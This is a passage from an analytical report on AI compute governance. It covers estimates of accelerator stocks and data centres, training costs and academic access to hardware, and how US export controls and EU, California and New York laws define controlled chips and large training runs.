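| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs 0.84. A country limited to weaker chips therefore needs more electricity for the same amount of computing, which makes its clusters easier to find.

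### How the counts are made

Chip companies rarely publish the number of accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates it from their revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the reported revenue from AI computing hardware, divides it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. Its model gave 4.3 million H100s and H200s up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure of 4 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, the model gave 2.54 million and Nvidia gave 3 million.

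Amazon does not report Trainium revenue separately, and the first estimate for that chip was much less accurate. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two large sites and guesses about their share of Amazon's fleet. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Outside estimates can be fairly accurate when the seller publishes its revenue, but they can be off by almost a factor of two when a company builds chips for itself. As more of the market moves to in-house chips, public counts may become less accurate unless governments require companies to report.

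Working out who owns the accelerators requires further inference. Nvidia disclosed that its five largest customers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI divided that share among the five using analysts' estimates and checked the result against each company's capital spending.

Analysts find data centres through permits, company announcements and satellite photographs, and often estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Colossus 2's estimated power is only 1.2 times New Carlisle's, so it is uncertain which is larger. Epoch AI had ranked New Carlisle first at the start of November, but the order changed within the month.

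The dataset leaves out many sites. The 86 it included in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only three were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The sales and ownership counts exclude gaming cards and still include chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks makers it doesn't track, such as Microsoft and several start-ups, add less than 10% to the world's stock.

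These totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship more computing power in 2026 than all the tracked designers had sold by the end of 2025.

### Does specialisation cause the concentration?

Design cost explains little about the present market, although it is the most obvious reason for specialised chips to have few suppliers. Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood TPU. Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for its GB200, which has a similar 8-bit speed, though that figure includes some of the surrounding server. At a saving of about $25,000 a chip, a company would recover $1 billion of design and software spending after 40,000 chips. That is a small order for Google, which spent $12 billion or more on TPUs in 2025, but an impossible one for a university. Design costs therefore limit entry to companies with very large orders.

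Software better explains Nvidia's lead among everyone else. Programs written with Nvidia's CUDA tools need reworking before they run on other chips. Google can do this once for its own models, but a chipmaker that sells to thousands of customers has to persuade each of them that the work is worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese accelerators as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. Nvidia keeps about 75% of the price of its GPUs after production costs. This is consistent with customers having few alternatives, but it could also result from the shortage that has existed for much of the period.

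That shortage is in manufacturing. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claimed that Google had to buy many Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs. Google had a good design and the money to produce it, so if the analyst is right, the limit was the supply of wafers, memory or packaging. In the short run, a new designer therefore mostly takes manufacturing capacity from other designers and adds little to the world's total output of accelerators.

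Fabrication is also concentrated for other advanced chips, so specialisation did not create the concentration. TSMC makes Apple's phone processors and AMD's server CPUs as well as AI accelerators. Few companies make the most advanced chips because each new factory costs so much and the experience of running one is hard to copy. Server CPUs have a second large source in Intel, which makes most of its own. Intel and AMD have long dominated server CPU design, and old software written for their chips has protected them much as CUDA protects Nvidia.

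HBM and advanced packaging are more closely tied to accelerators than lithography machines are. The three HBM makers also dominate ordinary memory, so the small number of companies is not new. But most HBM goes into accelerators, so restricting it would affect phones and bank servers far less than restricting lithography machines would. Huawei's reliance on stockpiled and smuggled memory suggests that a restriction on HBM would also be hard to evade.

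Specialisation has made the market more open in one respect, by helping the largest buyers to design their own chips. A new server CPU has to run decades of existing programs, while the first TPU had to run only a handful of Google's neural networks. Google could therefore enter the market without displacing anyone's software, and Amazon followed. Their entry reduced Nvidia's share of design but left ownership as concentrated as before.

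France's competition authority warned in June 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of the networks that join accelerators into clusters. The economist Diane Coyle, one of Sastry's co-authors, argues in *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's 2024 announcement of their paper, that monitoring hardware would help competition authorities keep the largest technology companies in check.

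Competition authorities and compute regulators would both find records of who holds the chips useful, but their aims can conflict. A competition authority wants more suppliers and easier switching between them, while compute is easiest to govern when there are few suppliers. Adding chip designers would cause little conflict, because their accelerators would still be made by TSMC and use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three companies. The conflict would be much greater if an authority or a government subsidy created new sources of advanced fabrication or HBM.

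## Costs and surveys: who can train large models

An organisation that owns no accelerators can still train a large model if it can rent enough of them for long enough. The number it needs depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic in the training run.

### From parameters to chips and dollars

Running a model takes about two operations for each parameter and each token, but training takes about six. The model first predicts the next token, at the usual cost of two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the layers from the error in that prediction. For each parameter, it spends two operations working out how the parameter should change and two more passing the error back to the layer before. This gives a simple rule:

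training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a mixture of experts, the rule counts only the parameters that each token uses. The rule fits reinforcement learning poorly. In that later stage of training, the model generates answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work is inference, which uses less of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity.

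Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 80 times as much as the example above. If each H100 averages 40% of its peak speed, the run takes 351 million chip-hours, or about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. At 30%, it would take about 217,000 chips for the same period.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts H100 rent at $2.82 an hour, so the run would cost about $990 million. This estimate may be too low, because the index shows almost the same price as in January 2026, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing a 35% rise between January and October. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 an hour from October. At that price the run would cost $1.6 billion.

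The table repeats the calculation for Intel's Xeon 8480+ server CPU, first with its matrix units and then with only its ordinary 32-bit circuits. All the figures use Nebius's prices and an assumed 40% utilisation. Nebius charges $0.015 an hour for one thread of an AMD server CPU, and the table uses that price for each of the Xeon's 112 threads. Memory for the CPUs would cost extra.

| Processor | Peak operations per second | Number needed for 90 days | Rent | Power for the processors alone |
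|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 trillion | 160,000 | $1.6 billion | 114 MW |
| Xeon with matrix units | 115 trillion | 1.4 million | $5 billion | 490 MW |
| Xeon without them | 7 trillion | 22 million | $81 billion | 7,800 MW |

Adding matrix units to the CPU cuts the number of processors needed by a factor of 16, and moving from that CPU to the H100 cuts it by a further factor of 9. In theory, a developer willing to pay three times the rent could do without accelerators. But 1.4 million CPUs is about nine times as many processors as Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has. They would also have to exchange results over slower links, so utilisation would probably fall far below 40%.

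Specialised chips make large training runs cheaper for everyone. Universities can buy the same accelerators as large companies, but they can't afford 160,000 of them.

### What developers spend

A company that buys accelerators still owns them after a training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) therefore counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year. They studied 41 models from late 2015 to 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. They found that the cost of training such models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9.

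Estimated by this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, but the hardware OpenAI used cost about $800 million to buy. The lower figure suits a company that will use its accelerators for other work afterwards, while the higher one is more realistic for a newcomer that has to buy a cluster before it has any customers. Renting avoids the purchase, but estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice as high as those from this method.

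If training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's, a run in July 2025 would have cost about $310 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, from 246 million H100-hours at about $2 each. This is about half the $990 million above, with fewer hours and lower rent each explaining about half of the gap. The figure for hours comes from vague public statements by xAI. Combined with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the run, it implies a utilisation of 57%, which is high for a run of this size. Either the hours or the FLOP estimate is therefore probably wrong, unless xAI did some of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

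Electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a large model, and research staff are a much larger part. Grok 4's training used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $40 million, or 8% of the total. Cottier and colleagues attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4, to research staff, 47% to 64% to computing hardware and 2% to 6% to energy.

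Epoch AI has compiled newer figures that cover whole companies. It used stock-market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and less reliable press reports for Anthropic.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | – |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
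| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

Most research compute goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide error margins. A company at the frontier may therefore spend ten times as much on research compute as on its final runs.

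A company behind the frontier can skip some of the experiments, because it can learn from rivals' publications or train on the output of their models. MiniMax, which rents all of its research compute, spent $141 million on it in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. So a company can train commercially useful models without owning a cluster, on a budget that many large firms could afford, if someone will rent it the chips.

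Renting GPUs became harder in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. By then, a new developer needed a long contract and usually had to pay part of the rent in advance.

Estimates of training compute have not kept up with the newest models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Only informal guesses exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Some of the 2025 estimates are also weak. For example, Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "Speculative".

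Analysts also cannot just extend the old trend, because a newer model may use less compute in its final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Company spending is better documented. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $990 million run in the example would equal about a tenth of that quarter's spending. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

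At the end of 2025, each of the five leading American developers could use at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times what the example needs. Some other organisations could complete the same run more slowly. Huawei's Horinger site, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, would take six months at the same utilisation. Perhaps a dozen or two organisations could therefore train a model on the scale of Grok 4, and many more could train one on the scale of GPT-4.

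### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project. Respondents typically had access to between one and eight GPUs for a few days at a time. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Only 10% had access to H100s. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and about 60% were PhD students, so the percentages are only a rough guide to academia as a whole.

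The team then measured how many days such hardware would take to train Pythia, a family of small language models with published training details. The times are for the fastest settings the team found.

| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s (gaming GPUs) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

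Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s can now do the job with less than half as many GPU-days. Better settings made a large difference, since the same four chips would need 41 days with the default ones. The four-GPU figures come from timing a few training steps on random data and scaling up to a full run, so they leave out delays from crashes and queues.

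The speed gap between gaming and data-centre GPUs widens as the model grows. Four A100s are about three times as fast as four RTX 3090s on the smallest model in the table and ten times as fast on the largest, although the A100's rated speed is only 4.4 times as high. An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and an A100 has 80. When a model doesn't fit, the software has to move parts of it between chips or into the host computer's memory, and the arithmetic units are idle during the transfers.

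A university group can therefore train a model with a billion parameters in a few weeks, but would need about 5,000 years to train Grok 4 on eight H100s.

*The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that many felt more limited by a shortage of talent than of compute. This is compatible with Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, because researchers who study small models, or have given up on large ones, may have enough hardware for their current projects. In Khandelwal and colleagues' sample, 70% to 80% used their GPUs to run models, adapt existing ones or train small ones. Only 17% trained general-purpose models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster three or less out of five.

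In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found from counts of published models that purely academic teams had become rarer in the most compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models. They also found that academics increasingly worked with models that companies had trained and published, and worried that fewer outsiders would be able to scrutinise influential models. Academics can test a published model without training one, but finding out why it behaves as it does may require training several versions with one thing changed in each.

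### The divide between countries

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the places where public cloud companies offer GPUs, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives their 2024 results. Thirty-nine countries hosted a public cloud region (a group of data centres that customers can choose by location), and 30 of them had at least one region with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference the "Compute South", and those with no GPUs "Compute Deserts".

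The count treats a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with 100,000, and it leaves out private clusters and public supercomputers. A local data centre may also give a government little control if a foreign company runs it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) addresses this by considering who operates each region and who designed its accelerators, as well as its location.

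Models are even more concentrated than data centres. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the commentator Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database in August 2026 and attributed nearly all of it to the United States and China. But researchers choose the models for that database by hand, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out, and might overlook smaller national projects. Including those projects would add many developers but very little compute.

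### Would governing compute entrench those who hold it?

Critics of compute governance fear that it would make this divide permanent. A government that can license training runs or allocate chips has power over everyone who needs them, and large companies can lobby for rules that favour them. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues, who share this concern, described control over computation as "fairly widely distributed".

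Rules that restrict supply would also benefit those who already own chips. The 2026 shortage had this effect without any new rule, and it raised prices for universities and start-ups. By October, rents for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, had risen 160%, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

Ordinary computers are widely distributed, but five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. That concentration arose with very little regulation, so leaving compute alone would not disperse it. Cottier and colleagues note that a small number of frontier developers might find it easier to agree on safety measures, but would also control a powerful technology with little public oversight. The objection to governing compute is therefore much stronger against a power to allocate chips or forbid training runs than against a duty to report them,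 which could give the public some check on the companies.

Governments could also provide compute themselves. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, which gives researchers time on computers contributed by public agencies and companies. Its capacity was equivalent to a few thousand H100s, well under 1% of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's cluster in Memphis. A respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned a Swiss programme with 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. At 40% utilisation and with no other users, a machine of that size could repeat GPT-4's training in about 59 days, but repeating Grok 4's would take four years.

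The European Union's plans are much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced accelerators each. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, one site would have about 60% of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in November 2026. With the previous generation of chips it would have less than a fifth, and private clusters will have grown by the time the sites open. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so the fund alone would pay for little more than half a gigawatt. The Commission expects private investors to add to it.

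Public compute at that scale would let European researchers and companies train models they cannot train now. It would do less to address the concern over state power, because a government would decide who could use the machines.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, also spread access, because someone else has already paid for the training and smaller versions run on ordinary servers. Gomes argues that these models are one of the few ways for countries without accelerators to build their own AI systems, and that restricting them would push users towards foreign cloud services or unsupervised copies. The evidence for the second effect is weak. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but employees breaking company rules may not resemble countries responding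 to restrictions.

The hardware measurements support the argument about access, because using a CPU is far less of a handicap for running a small model than for training a large one. But users of open-weight models depend on a few rich developers continuing to publish them. A rule on large training runs would also not cover people who remove a published model's safety training.

Sastry and colleagues themselves propose confining the rules to industrial-scale computing. At their assumed utilisation of 30% and a rent of $2.82 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would now cost about $260 million, half of what it cost at their 2024 prices. A reporting rule that cost $1 million to comply with would add 0.4%, which is unlikely to keep out anyone who could pay for the run. The same $1 million would end most university projects, so exempting small runs is very important.

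This reply holds only if the threshold rises over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then, a rule written for a handful of the richest developers would also cover companies well behind the frontier, which could struggle to afford compliance.

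## Legal texts: how rules define a controlled chip and a large training run

US export controls require sellers to get a licence for chips above a certain speed. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead place duties on developers who use more than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train a model.

### Measuring a chip

The US classification for advanced chips, 3A090, contains no definition of AI. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

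TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak speed, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on makers' data sheets. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed is half as high, which gives the same TPP. If number formats give different scores, the highest counts, so a maker can't lower a chip's score by quoting a different format.

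TPP counts only the multiply-and-add operations that take up most of a neural network's running time. It ignores caches, branch prediction and the other features that help a processor handle bank transfers. It therefore heavily favours chips with matrix units, and is a reasonable proxy for how useful a chip is for AI training.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100's 814-square-millimetre die gives it a density of 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced this test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Until then, the second test had been the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*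 explains.

| Category | A chip falls in it if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

Sellers need a licence to export chips in the first category to China, and officials refuse applications by default. For the second category, a seller can notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead.

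The density limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing one banned chip with several smaller ones, according to the National Law Review. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. Chips made from tenths of the design would have a TPP of 1,580 each and would escape the licence requirement, but a buyer would need ten times as many chips, with far more traffic between them.

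The density tests do not apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. These chips need a licence only if their TPP reaches 4,800. The table shows how the rules apply to five chips, using the speeds their makers state and approximate die areas. The Xeon's speed assumes its base clock of 2 GHz.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
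| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,800 | 19.4 | Controlled |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 296 trillion | 2,370 | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 838 trillion | 6,700 | 8.9 | Controlled |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D (gaming, made for China) | 594 trillion | 4,750 | 6.3 | Exempt as a gaming chip |
| Intel Xeon 8480+ (server CPU) | 229 trillion | 1,840 | 1.2 | Below every limit |

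The RTX 5090 scores higher than its usual 16-bit speed of 210 trillion operations per second would suggest. That figure assumes the chip keeps its running totals in 32 bits. With shorter totals it works twice as fast, and the operations still count as 16-bit because the legal bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied.

The H20 contains the same large die as the H100, with much of its arithmetic hardware switched off. Its TPP is 32 points under the 2,400 limit. The unused silicon lowers its density to just under 3.2, so a maker can meet a density limit by disabling part of a chip.

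The Xeon scores above 1,600, and only its low density keeps it out of the second category. The gaming exemption doesn't apply, because Intel sells it for data centres. If its matrix units ran at 2.75 GHz instead of 2 GHz, it would meet both limits for 3A090.b, so its status depends on which clock speed counts as the theoretical peak. By the same arithmetic, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P of 2024 scores about 4,200 at 2 GHz and would pass the main limit of 4,800 at 2.3 GHz. That limit is just below the score of Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. A few years ago, this fixed limit separated AI accelerators from all other chips, but it now falls in the middle of the range for gaming chips and near the top of the range for server processors.

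The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licensing to the whole world. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, objected that the rule would catch mainstream products for gaming, education and agriculture, whatever their use. SIA's members lose sales to such rules, but the table supports its point about gaming cards. The great majority of chips score far below 1,600, though, so the limits do not catch most ordinary computing.

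Chip factories make other companies' designs and may not know what a finished chip can do. US law requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips under 3A090.a unless the designer has official approval or someone can show otherwise. One way to rebut the presumption has been for an approved packaging company to attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a cruder test than TPP. Google's TPU v4, for example, has only 22 billion transistors, but its TPP of 4,400 and its density of more than 7 put it in the controlled category. In November 2026 the bureau restricted the ways to rebut the presumption for designers from China and a number of other countries.

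### Adding memory bandwidth

TPP and density both measure arithmetic, which limits training but usually doesn't limit the generation of words. The H20 falls below every threshold and has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. With the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the H20 therefore needs 15 milliseconds to produce a word for one user, while the H100 needs 18. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

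The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, added a memory bandwidth threshold to the regulations. For exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The bandwidth threshold applies to ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, so a maker can't avoid it by changing the type of memory.

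| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of refusal |

The rule names the first two chips as examples, and the MI325X comes within 0.5% of the TPP limit. Officials evidently fitted the numbers to products already on sale. That is not improper, but it means the TPP limit of 21,000 does not correspond to any particular level of danger or ability in AI.

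Meeting the two limits only gets an application considered. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips and that total sales of the product to China will stay below half of its US sales, measured in TPP. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications before each shipment, though it may test a sample. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must vouch that the buyer will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. This applies to models of any size. The rule now sets conditions on customers and software as well as hardware, because two chips with the same specifications can do very different work.

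### Counting rented computing power

The bureau's interim final rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with companies that rent chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips involved.

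Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take 386 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than 50 years. Training in 8 bits could at best halve these times.

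The limit is therefore well below what a frontier developer needs. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, calls it notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much without a licence. The rule's licence exception allowed 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), or about 1,700 H100s. Newer chips reach the lower limit in smaller numbers. At its 8-bit speed, one of Nvidia's Rubin chips scores 140,000 TPP, so 86 of them exceed the limit. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72, so two racks would be over it.

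For inference, 758 H100s are enough to run a substantial service. If each handles 12 conversations at once, as in the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter model, they can serve about 9,000 users simultaneously. The rule therefore allows a medium-sized chatbot but prevents any large training run at a single site.

Customers might split their rentals among several sites, so the limit also applies to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay within the limit at every one if it did not join them into a single system.

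The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use requires permission. If a customer refuses to identify its users, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the doubt first. The rule therefore depends on records of customers and ownership, which chip specifications do not contain.

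### An exemption for recommendations

The November rule also distinguishes between kinds of AI work. No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". The text quoted by WilmerHale requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. Online shops and social media companies use such systems. The exemption does not cover anything that generates new text, images, audio, video or software.

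This line could not have been drawn from chip specifications, because recommendation systems and language models run on the same accelerators. An operator can switch a cluster from one to the other by loading different software. A cluster that ranked videos by day and trained a language model at night would lose the exemption, but the regulator could not detect the change from the hardware. The safeguard is that the supplier has to tell the bureau who the customer is, how much TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made.

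The definition may also become outdated. A shop that uses a language model to rank its products might qualify, while one that uses the same model to write a sentence explaining each suggestion would not, even though the two need almost the same computing power.

It is not entirely certain that the exemption even exists. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds that the regulation conflicts with its own preamble, in which officials wrote that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten, also a law firm, advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

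WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to impose every part of the rule, for two reasons. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power over a network was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. A court could agree that 758 H100s are worth regulating but hold that Congress must first authorize the bureau to do it.

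### Counting the training run

The other kind of rule applies to models rather than chips, based on the number of operations used to train them. The United States briefly combined the two. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the parameters of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The government never enforced that control, and the November 2026 rule abolished it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

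| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
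| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents, for large developers |

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rent and utilisation assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $26 million, which many companies could afford. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more compute than that.

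Crossing the European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. California's law sets a firm threshold and gives no one the power to designate models below it. Its revenue test also exempts companies with low revenue from the heavier duties, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model as large as any rival's and have to disclose less about it to the public.

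New York's legislature first passed a version with two further tests. One required the training run to cost more than $100 million, which nearly every run of 10²⁶ operations would at current rental prices for computing. The other covered a smaller model trained on the output of a frontier model, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation is a serious problem for any threshold because the smaller model gains abilities from computing that somebody else did earlier.

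The laws also differ on which computing counts towards a model's total. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so the same model can have a different total under each law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The researchers who removed Llama 2's safety training for $200 would have been far below that threshold.

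Unlike TPP, these laws don't adjust for bit length, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. If a chip runs twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8, its TPP is the same in both formats, but a developer who trains in 4 bits for the same number of chip-hours will record twice as many FLOP. As developers move to shorter formats, the training compute counted under these laws will grow faster than the hardware used for training.

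### Whether the thresholds measure risk

Hooker, who named the hardware lottery, published the best-known criticism of these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, Hooker led a research laboratory at Cohere, whose language models such rules might cover. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly and, like Sastry and colleagues, notes that scaling laws predict specific abilities poorly. Better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can all improve a model with little additional training FLOP, and the total excludes any extra computing done when the model is used. Hooker also found no good scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

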